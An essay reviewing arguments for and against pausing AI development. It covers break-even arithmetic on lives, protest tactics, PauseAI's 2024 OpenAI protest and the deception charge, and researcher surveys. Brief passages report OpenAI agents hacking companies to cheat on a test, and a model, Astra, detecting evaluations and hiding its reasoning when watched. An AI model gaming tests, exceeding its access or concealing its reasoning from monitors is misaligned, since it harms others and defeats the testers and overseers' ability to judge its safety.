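If AI would have prevented every death during a five-year pause, the pause is worth it only if it cuts the risk by at least 3.75 points. The required cut falls to about 1.9 points if AI would have prevented half of the deaths, and to about 0.4 if it would have prevented a tenth. In Barnett's two five-year cases, a 10-point cut justifies the pause whatever the share, but a 0.001-point cut does not if AI would have prevented more than one death in 3,750. His ten-year case is closer. A one-point cut saves 80 million expected lives, and about 600 million people would die in the decade at current rates, so the delay is not worth it if AI would have prevented more than about 13% of those deaths. Barnett wrote that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die, which is more than the 600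 million total.

Whether a pause seems worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. At that level of risk, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it removes a little under a fifth of the risk, even if AI would have prevented every death during those years. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, even a pause that removed all of it would be worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than about 27% of those deaths. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it.

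The calculation leaves out the prosperity that Barnett expects from AI, and including it would raise the break-even point. But people could still use existing models during a pause on training. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity with roots in EA, says today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. If so, fewer people would die because of a pause. Extinction would also kill children, whereas most people who die during a delay are old. This age difference matters less if AI would have given old people many more healthy decades.

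Counting future generations greatly lowers the break-even point. If extinction prevented just one further generation of 8 billion people, it would halve. Bostrom, whose essay *Astronomical Waste* Barnett was answering, estimated that a future in space could support far more than 10^23 human lives. At 10^23, even the 0.001-point cut is worth 10^18 expected lives, about three billion times the number of people who die in five years. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

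Barnett has two replies. The first is that an asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build their own civilisation. This would be a disaster for the 8 billion people who died, but the future would still contain intelligent beings. The argument removes the huge number from the calculation only if those beings' lives would be worth about as much as human ones. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they would be worthless adds back an expected loss of 10^17 lives.

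He therefore has to rely on his second reply, that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. A delay might only postpone a transition to AI control that happens anyway, and he wants evidence that it would permanently change the long-run outcome. That demand is reasonable, but the same standard makes it hard to claim that replacement would leave the far future no worse. One commenter said that his values would not disappear when he died, and that he would rather those 10^23 lives did not involve torture.

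Barnett also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very fast. Barnett's argument is therefore hard to use in support of acceleration. It also assumes that people would survive the early accidents, which supporters of a pause doubt.

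### How the 2023 arguments have aged

Some of the case against a pause depended on how weak AI was in 2023. A pause now would leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4, so Belrose's worry that they would lack capable models to study is much weaker. One LessWrong commenter accepted that a pause in 2023 might have come too early and discredited the idea, but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to do so. The overhang argument has weakened less, because chips would keep improving while training was paused.

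Belrose's optimism about alignment looks weaker after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The economist Noah Smith, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), describes the agents as trying to cheat on a test by hacking companies. The attack shows that models much stronger than GPT-4 can cause serious harm when they work unsupervised, but it does not refute her claim about training, because it was not a secret plan to kill people. When Amodei called for slower progress that September, he cited the attack and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. If that happened, the gradual progress that Belrose wanted to protect from a pause might end even if there were no pause.

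The case for conditional pauses has also become harder to make, because such pauses need tests that work. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Earlier, though, the company had stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding how good Astra was at hacking. A conditional pause can therefore happen, at least briefly, when a dangerous ability is obvious, but it is much harder to design one that depends on whether a model is hiding something.

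New evidence has complicated the argument that AI development would simply move to China. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American work. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, so restrictions might shrink the American lead without eliminating it. However, the analysis looked at delayed releases and limits on computing power rather than a total stop, which would erase either lead if it lasted several years.

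Alexander thinks many opponents are still arguing against the wrong proposal. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter describes an agreement that America and China could both verify, but an opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The supporter suggests agreeing on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it, while existing chatbots keep running. This is close to what the anonymous researcher wanted in 2023, except that it would bind two governments. The supporter quotes PauseAI and Yudkowsky in favour of an international halt and says almost nobody wants a unilateral one.

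"Almost nobody" was too strong. Elmore has written that she personally thinks a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause, because it would slow development worldwide. Alexander later wrote an essay against what he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that responsible companies and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. His objection, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that a global pause is the best plan but will probably fail, and that the world will then need companies that take alignment seriously to be among those still building. Mowshowitz replied that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on, though he thought the practical differences between the two positions were smaller than they appeared.

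## Whether protest costs access and credibility

Somebody who wants a pause can still think it unwise to protest for one. People who work with governments and AI labs depend on their goodwill. A policy adviser needs legislators' staff to return calls, and an outside tester needs a lab to provide access to its models. Some of these people fear that activists are eroding that goodwill.

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Stephen Clare (2023) objected to the activists' demand rather than to protest itself. He observed that people who oppose housebuilding in Britain rarely say so. Their most effective organisation calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and its campaigns in the 1940s helped shape a planning system that grants permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Clare thought AI campaigners should similarly ask for companies to be required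 to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Companies would also face independent audits and have to compensate people whose livelihoods automation disrupted. If no company could meet these conditions, development would stop even though no one had called for that.

Comments on Clare's post gave him some support. One commenter's team had found that 70% of people favoured regulating AI in roughly the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 51% supported a pause on AI research. But only 25% opposed the pause, so it was a poor political choice only compared with regulation. Another commenter thought housing was a poor guide, because construction companies are much weaker than AI firms and no country fears falling behind China in housebuilding.

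Clare's plan is also in tension with the honesty argument. Campaigners can ask for tests in good faith if they would be happy to accept a model that passed, but if they expect every model to fail and don't say so, they are doing what Leahy and Gabe complained about.

### How a protest could do damage

People who say that protest "costs credibility" may mean guilt by association, the harm done by making an unwinnable demand, or the anger of lab staff. Each of these would show up in a different place.

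Marcus Abramovitch accused PauseAI of "juvenile stunts that make EA/AI safety advocates look less serious" in the November 2024 forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*. If he is right, officials who have seen a protest would take other AI safety people less seriously, even those who did not take part, and wilder tactics would do more harm.

This requires outsiders to lump the groups together, and even insiders do. Another critic in the thread complained that a press release made PauseAI sound like "tinfoil wearing nutjobs", and a reader pointed out that the release appeared to come from Stop AI. Abramovitch wrote that protesters call Altman and Amodei evil. When Søren Elverlin replied that the video offered as evidence didn't show this, Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Hassabis and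 Amodei were reckless. If regular forum readers make these mistakes, a busy congressional aide probably will too, so PauseAI can damage other groups' reputations partly through things it never did.

Some people worry about the demand for a pause itself, more than about the protests. In a LessWrong discussion in March 2025, one user argued that AI safety had "very limited political capital" and that a pause was not going to happen. The user thought that asking for one would make a person sound unreasonable and give listeners an easy excuse to ignore their other opinions. This user preferred to persuade labs to adopt control measures, which are safeguards meant to work even if a model has harmful aims. Another user warned against demands that "get you thrown out of the room", but was glad that somebody was keeping the idea of a pause alive in case of a major disaster.

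If asking for a pause is itself what damages an advocate's access and credibility, a polite letter requesting a treaty should do as much damage as a march. A legislator who refuses a pause should also be less open to a smaller request from the same person later. Elmore's view of bargaining implies the opposite, that a legislator who has refused a pause will see outside testing as a compromise. Any damage from asking for a pause should also shrink as a pause becomes more plausible, so an estimate from early 2025 may be out of date.

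Protests could do harm by angering lab staff, even if voters and politicians loved them. A participant in the thread *Alistair's shortform* imagined people blockading OpenAI's offices and listed "OpenAI engineers becoming hostile to safety efforts" among the possible consequences. Safety teams might then lose arguments inside the company, and outside testers might lose access. The anonymous lab researcher from the 2023 debate had a milder worry, that even if nobody got angry, public pressure would make labs work on looking good instead of reducing risk.

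Some activists would count hostility as a success. One supporter wrote under Clare's post that PauseAI's main benefit was to stigmatise the industry and so cut its funding, recruits and prestige. Good relations with the industry's staff would hinder activists who have that aim.

The blockade example also helps explain why people argue about this so bitterly. Even if most people who consider a blockade conclude that it would backfire, the few who disagree can go ahead, and everyone bears the consequences. A researcher can ignore a colleague's project that seems useless, but an adviser who thinks a protest is harmful believes that strangers are damaging the adviser's own reputation.

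Throwaway81, an anonymous EA Forum user who had worked on policy consultation projects, compared newcomers to AI policy to a beginner from a casual football league who tries to join a professional team that is scoring some goals, or who doesn't even know the team exists. In this comparison, the beginner makes the professionals look bad to their opponents, and they waste energy guarding against the beginner's mistakes. Greg Colbourn, who supported a pause, replied that nobody on the pitch was really trying to score and that many were taking money to throw the match. Throwaway81 called this completely false but said they couldn't elaborate.

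Throwaway81 also argued that two experienced people with good Washington connections would achieve more than PauseAI's junior staff for the same money. That may well be right, but an organisation can be an inefficient use of a donation without harming anyone else's work. Colbourn said he would welcome such a team and thought the difficulty was finding well-connected people willing to go all out for a pause.

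### What experiments on protest measured

A critic on LessWrong replied to a PauseAI volunteer by citing a psychology paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. The paper describes an "activist's dilemma", in which the tactics that attract the most attention also reduce support.

In the first experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. One version of the article described a peaceful march. The other two described unlawful actions, such as breaking into an animal-testing facility, at two levels of extremity. Participants then rated the group:

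| What participants read about | Identification with the group | Support for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful march | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| Extreme protest | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Highly extreme protest | 2.28 | 2.62 |

Support fell when the activists broke the law but differed little between the two unlawful versions. The researchers attribute the fall to readers identifying less with the activists. They found the same pattern with fictional Black Lives Matter protests, among both African Americans and other participants. They also found it with fictional protests against Donald Trump, regardless of what participants already thought of his candidacy. In two further studies, self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

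These results count against Stop AI's plan to barricade offices. They are much less relevant to PauseAI, whose members pledge to obey the law and whose protests resemble the peaceful march, the version that did best. The first experiment can't show whether marching is better than not protesting, because all three groups of participants read about a protest. However, the paper also counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic. Jumping on stage to call a speaker a murderer probably qualifies. It is less clear whether chanting that an executive is reckless does. One forum user thought the chant was pretty tame and less extreme than the signs in the first result of a Google search for "protest".

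The PauseAI volunteer replied that the ratings mostly measured support for a group, whereas activists care about support for the cause. If a bystander says, "I agree with them, but I can't stand their methods", the volunteer argued, the agreement is what matters. The critic answered that the bystander may have agreed before the protest and may agree less after it. The volunteer accepted that the anti-Trump experiment gave some evidence of harm to the cause itself, but thought AI might differ because opinion on it is less polarised.

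When Dickens was deciding whether to donate to PauseAI, he worried that studies of protest did not have a good replication record and that, if violent protests backfire, some peaceful ones might too. After reviewing all the high-quality studies he could find, he became more confident that peaceful protests work and judged PauseAI's tactics consistent with those in the studies. His review is reasonable evidence against a general public backlash, but it does not settle how Senate aides or OpenAI engineers react, and the inside game depends on their cooperation.

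In *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, the LessWrong writer Thane feared that many people would first hear about the danger from AI through "those crazy fringe protestors" and dismiss it afterwards. He thought a protest conveys little information, so a hostile newspaper could easily liken the marchers to vandals or anti-technology terrorists. Elmore called this a strong conclusion with no evidence. When Thane asked for her evidence, she acknowledged that there was no great dataset but said she was confident in her model of social change.

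A PauseAI volunteer who had handed out leaflets gave a more useful answer. The volunteer said strangers were most suspicious when they thought the leafleters were in favour of AI, and estimated that between a quarter and a half were open to the idea of extinction risk. Most of the others, by the volunteer's account, didn't object but paid more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. One volunteer's impressions are weak evidence, and people who stop for a leaflet differ from those who walk past. Still, the volunteer described none of the instinctive hostility that Thane expected.

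### Whether the radicals help the moderates

Protests that seem extreme could help the wider movement by making moderate demands look more reasonable, which is known as the radical flank effect. One commenter on Clare's post cited Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and credited such demands with bringing the more moderate target of 2050 into the mainstream. The order of events fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the protests caused the change.

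Charlie Harrison's *Go mobilize* (2023) examines a different precedent, the campaign against genetically modified crops. Protests brought about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, and small demonstrations attracted far more coverage than their size would suggest. AI protests had also received coverage out of proportion to their size. But few policymakers in 2023 saw AI as a threat to human existence, and Harrison was unsure whether any supported a pause. He considered this lack of political allies the main obstacle.

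By 2026 the activists had some allies in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, and Sanders spoke about catastrophic risk in the Senate. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, nevertheless argued in *‘Pausing AI’ is bad policy and worse politics* that the campaign was making AI politics worse. He addressed readers who care mainly about catastrophe.

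Leicht argued that radicals help moderates only when some moderates share their broad goal and propose softer means, and he could not find any who did. Within hours, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the bill's whole premise, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin had offered a more moderate AI proposal, but to Leicht it hardly seemed to address the same problems. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, but Leicht thought this would put moderates off further, since ideas shared by the populist left and right rarely attract the 60 senators needed to pass a law.

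He also thought that partial victories are worth less in AI policy than in climate policy. A climate activist gains from almost any cut in emissions, but a moderate who borrows from the AI protesters will probably adopt their popular concerns about jobs and big tech companies and leave out extinction. Leicht considered a halt in America alone worse than no halt, because development would restart in places with less democratic control.

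The senators' reaction is the clearest public evidence that demanding a halt can provoke contempt. But the bill they were reacting to came from two prominent left-wing politicians and would have stopped data centres nationwide. Their reaction doesn't show what they thought of PauseAI, and Leicht gave no example of them refusing to meet a moderate safety group.

One of Leicht's predictions supports the activists' case. He expected legislators to condemn the moratorium to show that their own proposals were not against growth. Doing so would make it safer for a senator to propose some regulation, which is roughly what Elmore meant by shifting the Overton window. Leicht thought pause advocates could hardly want this outcome, which is true of those who want only a pause.

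His critics doubted that the goodwill he wanted to protect would achieve much. He favoured transparency rules, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever the audits found. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that people propose a pause because they consider such measures inadequate. Someone who thinks audits can't prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to keep legislators friendly until they pass an audit law than someone who thinks audits could.

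### How politicians and their staff have reacted

PauseAI's lobbying is a more direct test, because its members ask politicians in person for a pause, the demand that supposedly disqualifies them. Meindertsma has said that protests are a small part of the group's work and that most of its results came from volunteers quietly emailing and meeting politicians.

In 2026 PauseAI US brought volunteers to Washington for a conference, a protest outside the Capitol and meetings with congressional offices. The organisers arranged meetings for at least sixty people. They told volunteers to ask first for a global treaty to halt frontier AI and a public statement on extinction risk. The fallback was to ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal.

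One participant, who works for MIRI but attended in a personal capacity, described several of these meetings. Two aides came to one, and staff at others asked about timelines for dangerous AI and the group's relations with the labs. Representative Veronica Escobar was due to attend a meeting but only had time to say hello because of a vote. Another organiser had won over his representative's office after following up for weeks. Volunteers were therefore able to get meetings and raise a smaller request even though their first was unwinnable. It is impossible to tell whether the first request helped or hurt the smaller one, and the participant acknowledged that it is a staffer's job to be friendly.

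Connor Leahy told the volunteers about a less friendly aide, who had asked whether they were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the answer was an international deal, as in the Cold War. By his account, this at least gave the aide something to think about. Leahy is an advocate describing his own success, but his story suggests that aides can think badly of activists before meeting them, and that a calm explanation may repair some of the damage.

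The protest at the Capitol drew little attention from outsiders. The participant thought this was because Washington has so many protests, and valued the protest mainly for building solidarity among the volunteers. A protest that few people notice is unlikely to discredit anyone, but it also won't put much pressure on Congress.

Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she needed more public support, which is slight evidence for the activists' side. Politicians do tell visitors what they want to hear, but they do this with moderate visitors too.

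None of the critics in these exchanges named a safety group that had lost a meeting, a contract or access to a model because of protesters. This is only weak evidence that protest has done no harm, because officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why, and people in jobs like Throwaway81's may be unable to discuss it. Hostility among lab staff would also be hard to trace to lawful marches, particularly after OpenAI's employees had to shelter in place over a reported threat from one of Stop AI's founders. The claim that protest has already reduced the community's access is therefore plausible but undocumented, and it warrants less confidence than its proponents usually express.

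Staying silent can also weaken a person's influence, so people who do it to protect their credibility need some idea of when they will speak up. In a reply under *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025, a technical researcher wrote that the policy professionals they met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. The researcher doubted that anyone would listen to people who reached powerful positions without ever having expressed an opinion.

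### Small turnouts

Critics also treat small crowds as a reason to dismiss the protesters. Elmore found this infuriating, and wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that "EAs wouldn't come to protests, then they pointed to my protests being small". She has a point, because people who stay away for fear of embarrassment make the protest more embarrassing for those who go. When people stay away for this reason, low turnout shows that the AI safety community is reluctant to march, but it is weak evidence of what the public thinks of a pause.

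One EA Forum user pointed out, though, that effective altruism is so small that even if all its members attended a protest, it would be "pathetically small" without anyone else. A large protest needs other groups, such as AI ethicists, and effective altruists would have to stop mocking them.

Elmore maintained that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. A LessWrong user disagreed, citing German protests he had joined over internet freedom and a railway station in his home town. Both had started large after heavy media coverage, without months of small demonstrations. He thought that a movement that hadn't grown for many months was unlikely to start growing, and that the early protests might even make people slightly more resistant to the cause. Elmore said attendance at her San Francisco protests had stayed roughly constant at 25 to 40, although the group had added other cities.

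Other users replied that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest, which the railway campaign could draw on. One compared countries after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, saying that Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, saw mass protests, while countries without one saw almost none. This seems the best account of what small protests can do. They may never grow steadily into large ones, but they can leave behind organisers who know what to do when something frightens the public.

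The later marches fit this account better than one of steady growth. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, many more than Elmore had drawn in San Francisco, but PauseAI organised that march with Pull the Plug, and many of the marchers came to protest other problems with AI. A broader coalition makes a protest harder to dismiss as tiny, but it also brings in more people whom moderates may find embarrassing.

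## The 2024 Pentagon protest and the charge of deception

Critics have sometimes blamed PauseAI for things that other people did, but the best documented complaint against the movement concerns its own announcement of a protest. Elmore organised the protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024. Mikhail Samin, a sympathiser who had made a website arguing for a moratorium on AI, attended and the next day accused the organisers of misleading the people who came.

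### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's usage policy governs how customers may use its public products, such as ChatGPT. Until 10 January 2024, it barred activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had rewritten the page without announcing it. The new version still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

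A spokesman said OpenAI wanted a clearer policy and declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Outside experts were suspicious of the new wording. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought it would allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as the company stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the policy now put legality ahead of safety.

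Six days after the change, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was developing open-source cybersecurity software with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). It had also held early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* noted that Makanju said OpenAI would keep its ban on developing weapons.

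### What the organisers announced

Elmore had planned a general protest against OpenAI before the policy became news. She then paired the "big ask" of a pause with a "small ask", a specific demand tied to the headlines. The organisers wrote in their announcement (PauseAI, 2024) that OpenAI had deleted its language on military uses and that TIME had then reported the company would take the Pentagon as a client. They demanded that OpenAI end the relationship and take no military clients. They added that nobody could trust OpenAI if it could revise its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience. They left out the cybersecurity work, the talks about veterans and the ban on weapons that OpenAI had kept.

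The first version also mistakenly called the revised document OpenAI's charter. The charter sets out the company's mission, so changing it to allow military work would have been much more serious than editing the rules for customers. Elmore found the mistake before the protest, spent hours correcting it wherever she could, told the protesters and added a note acknowledging it.

Dozens of people came. Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI later that year, co-organised the event through a group called No AGI. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office, opposing military AI and AGI* repeated that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client but didn't explain what the work was, so the organisers' omission reached people who never saw the announcement.

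### Samin's charge

Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake. He objected to the corrected version because he thought it would lead readers to conclude that OpenAI had changed a rule so that it could help the military fight. In his view, OpenAI's work with the military was beneficial, and its rules for public products had never stopped it from signing a separate contract with the Pentagon, even for weapons.

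He had told Elmore this privately on 31 January. In the comments under *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, he quoted his warning that "taking the Pentagon as a client" sounded like OpenAI was helping with offensives. He had suggested writing instead that OpenAI says it is working with DARPA on cybersecurity, that nobody outside knows whether it is also working on weapons, and that its governance structure wouldn't prevent that. The phrase stayed in after Elmore, by his account, asked how she could anticipate such misunderstandings and said she wouldn't write anything technically false.

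Samin also had some evidence that people were misled. Three participants he spoke to the day after the protest were surprised to learn what the Pentagon work was. A housemate had lost interest in attending after a short conversation about the details. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists attended to oppose military uses of AI that might be helping Israel, and Samin thought they might have stayed home if they had known more.

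He proposed a test for any public campaign: people who learn more about the situation should become more likely to attend, not less. The test is useful because it catches messages that are literally true but misleading, and applying it doesn't require knowing the organiser's intentions. The result depends on which details people learn, though. Somebody who heard about the DARPA software might lose interest, while somebody who also read Suchman's comments might become keener. But the housemate's case clearly fails the test, and the omission gained the organisers little, since all three surprised participants told Samin that they would happily have joined a general protest against OpenAI's recklessness.

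### Elmore's defence

Elmore replied that she had made a mistake, corrected it and never meant to deceive anyone. She said she hadn't expected people to assume that the work involved weapons. She had thought about the issue for so long that she could no longer judge how it would look to a newcomer, and her proofreaders had the same problem. In other communications she had mentioned that the ban on weapons remained, and asked how anyone could know that OpenAI wouldn't drop it next.

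She also thought her demand stood regardless of which document OpenAI had changed or what the first project was. She saw cybersecurity as "a foot in the door" for further military involvement, and thought it sensible to ask the company to reverse a recent step towards working with militaries. When Samin raised the details, she took him to be arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless, which to her wasn't the point. She added that space was limited and that many rationalists underestimate how much extra words weaken a campaign. That is true of a placard, but it is a weak excuse for an announcement several paragraphs long, which had room to add "on cybersecurity".

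Elmore conceded more as the discussion went on. She said that if she had thought it through, she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite, because it depended on the charter mistake. She had been busy with logistics and had rushed to fix the one word that horrified her. She wrote that if someone had handed her a press release with all the necessary revisions, she would have sent that instead.

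The two then argued over what they had said to each other. Elmore said she had told Samin a few weeks before the protest that she had made her decisions and needed no more of his input. Samin called this false, offered to show their messages to a third party, and said he would bet up to $20,000 on it at odds of 99 to 1. Lucie Philippon, another forum user, thought a misunderstanding was more likely than a lie, since the two seemed to have misunderstood each other several times.

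Samin also hardened his accusation. His original post didn't name Elmore and acknowledged that well-meaning people can fail to revise a plan in time. He later named her, withdrew some of his more generous comments and wrote that she had understood his warning but left the message unchanged. He compared the reasoning to the kind that led to the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The warning makes Elmore's case worse because she had been told that readers might be misled, but it doesn't show that she wanted to mislead them.

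### Misleading or deceptive

In a reply to Samin's post, a forum user called Jason imagined receiving the flyer while knowing almost nothing about AI safety. If he later found out what the Pentagon work was, he would consider the flyer significantly misleading and probably stop listening to the organisation. He might also end up with a slightly better opinion of OpenAI than if he had never seen the flyer. He didn't think the difference between a charter and a usage policy mattered to this reaction. He took no position on whether the flyer was deceptive, because that would require judging its author's intentions. His comment received 49 points and Samin's post received 19.

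Another comment made the same distinction, that "deception requires a deceiver". Samin answered that he was accusing the community as a whole, which could deceive people even if each member had an excuse. Few readers will take "deceptive" that way, especially in a title that refers to "an EA" and "her project". The public evidence supports "misleading" but does not prove "deceptive".

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, criticised the message more harshly but was more forgiving about how it came about. He had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He argued that terms of service are promises users make to a company, so OpenAI hadn't broken a commitment by editing them. He also saw little reason to think that military work increased the risk of extinction, and he worried that organisers would use his presence at a pause protest to support unrelated demands.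 PauseAI therefore lost one previous protester's attendance because of the message, a smaller loss than losing access to a lab or a minister.

The evidence on the usage policy, though, supported Samin and Habryka less than they thought. Makanju described the old text as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, and said many people had thought it would rule out projects like these. An OpenAI spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such uses, and that the update gave the company "the ability to have these discussions". Samin was probably right that a separate contract could have overridden the public rules. But OpenAI's own staff linked the change to its work with the Pentagon, so the protesters had grounds for doing the same.

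Samin wanted the community to adopt mechanisms, such as fact-checks and stronger norms against unilateral action, to stop one organiser from spreading a message other people knew to be misleading. JWS, a commenter who usually sided with Elmore against rationalist critics, called the affair a storm in a teacup and asked whether Samin wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to scan every press release. JWS thought communities enforce norms by arguing about them in public, as the forum was then doing. Elmore wrote that PauseAI US wasn't an EA organisation and would not submit to EA checks.

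Samin's warning to Elmore twelve days before the protest was an informal check. It failed because she didn't understand his point or didn't act on it. A formal body would have had no power over PauseAI US either. Going by Elmore's own account, a finished redraft would have had a better chance than more objections.

### The agreement of 2026

OpenAI's military work went beyond what it had described in January 2024. Fortune reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) that by October the company was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier, though it still prohibited weapons.

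In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hours later OpenAI reached its own deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). Altman announced that the military would run OpenAI's models on its classified network. He said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required that humans remain responsible for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026).

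Altman soon admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed", as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman in Damage Control Mode*. On 2 March OpenAI added to its statement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that new language ruled out domestic surveillance through purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department of War* (2026) also lists a ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently. This ban is narrower than the 2024 rule, which prohibited customers from developing or using weapons at all.

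In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had accepted "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. He ran the rival that had just lost the work, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest by about three dozen people outside OpenAI that week. One was David Krueger, a computer science professor who believes AI could cause human extinction and wanted to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". Others had come about surveillance, billionaires or data centres, and one engineer was angriest about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

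Some of these protesters could recite obscure details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two. At least the first group passes Samin's test, because they knew the details and came anyway. Several also said they were loyal to Claude, which American forces were using in operations in Iran. Anthropic would also have failed to meet the 2024 demand that a lab take no military clients.

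Elmore's worry has held up well. She said in 2024 that a small military project could lead to larger ones and that OpenAI's policies might not restrain the company, and two years later it had a deal to put its models on a classified network. The deal doesn't show that the 2024 policy edit was decisive, since Anthropic's refusal created the opening and OpenAI could have signed a separate contract under either version of the policy. It also doesn't resolve Habryka's doubt about whether military work makes extinction more likely.

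A contract signed in 2026 doesn't make the announcement's wording accurate, because people who read it in February 2024 were likely to form a false belief about what OpenAI was doing that month. Samin's rejected alternative holds up much better. It described the cybersecurity work, with a warning that nothing in OpenAI's governance would stop the company from going further. Elmore made nearly the same point to VentureBeat on the day of the protest, when she asked what the company's policies were for if they didn't restrict it.

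## Whether activists misstate the science of AI risk

The announcement of the Pentagon protest was misleading about one company's work. Some critics complain more broadly that activists get the science of AI risk wrong. This complaint covers several claims, and the activists have a much better case on some than on others.

### Whether scientists agree that AI may cause extinction

Matrice Jacobine, an EA Forum user, argued in November 2024 that scientists had no consensus on AI risk like the one on climate change. Jacobine compared PauseAI's protests to a hypothetical Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. Greg Colbourn replied that there was "enough of a scientific consensus that extinction risk from AGI is real and significant". He thought a better comparison was the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Elmore asked how people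 thought such consensuses came about, and said fighting the industry's obfuscation was a big part of it. Her reply partly concedes Jacobine's point, because it implies that the consensus still has to be built.

Colbourn's side can cite the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Besides Altman, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Anthropic's Daniela Amodei and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim among the signatories. But the statement is one sentence long and gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% this century and people who expect to die by 2030 could both sign it. The statement also can't show how common the view is, because people who disagreed didn't sign.

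Surveys are better evidence of that. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

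AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition of its survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

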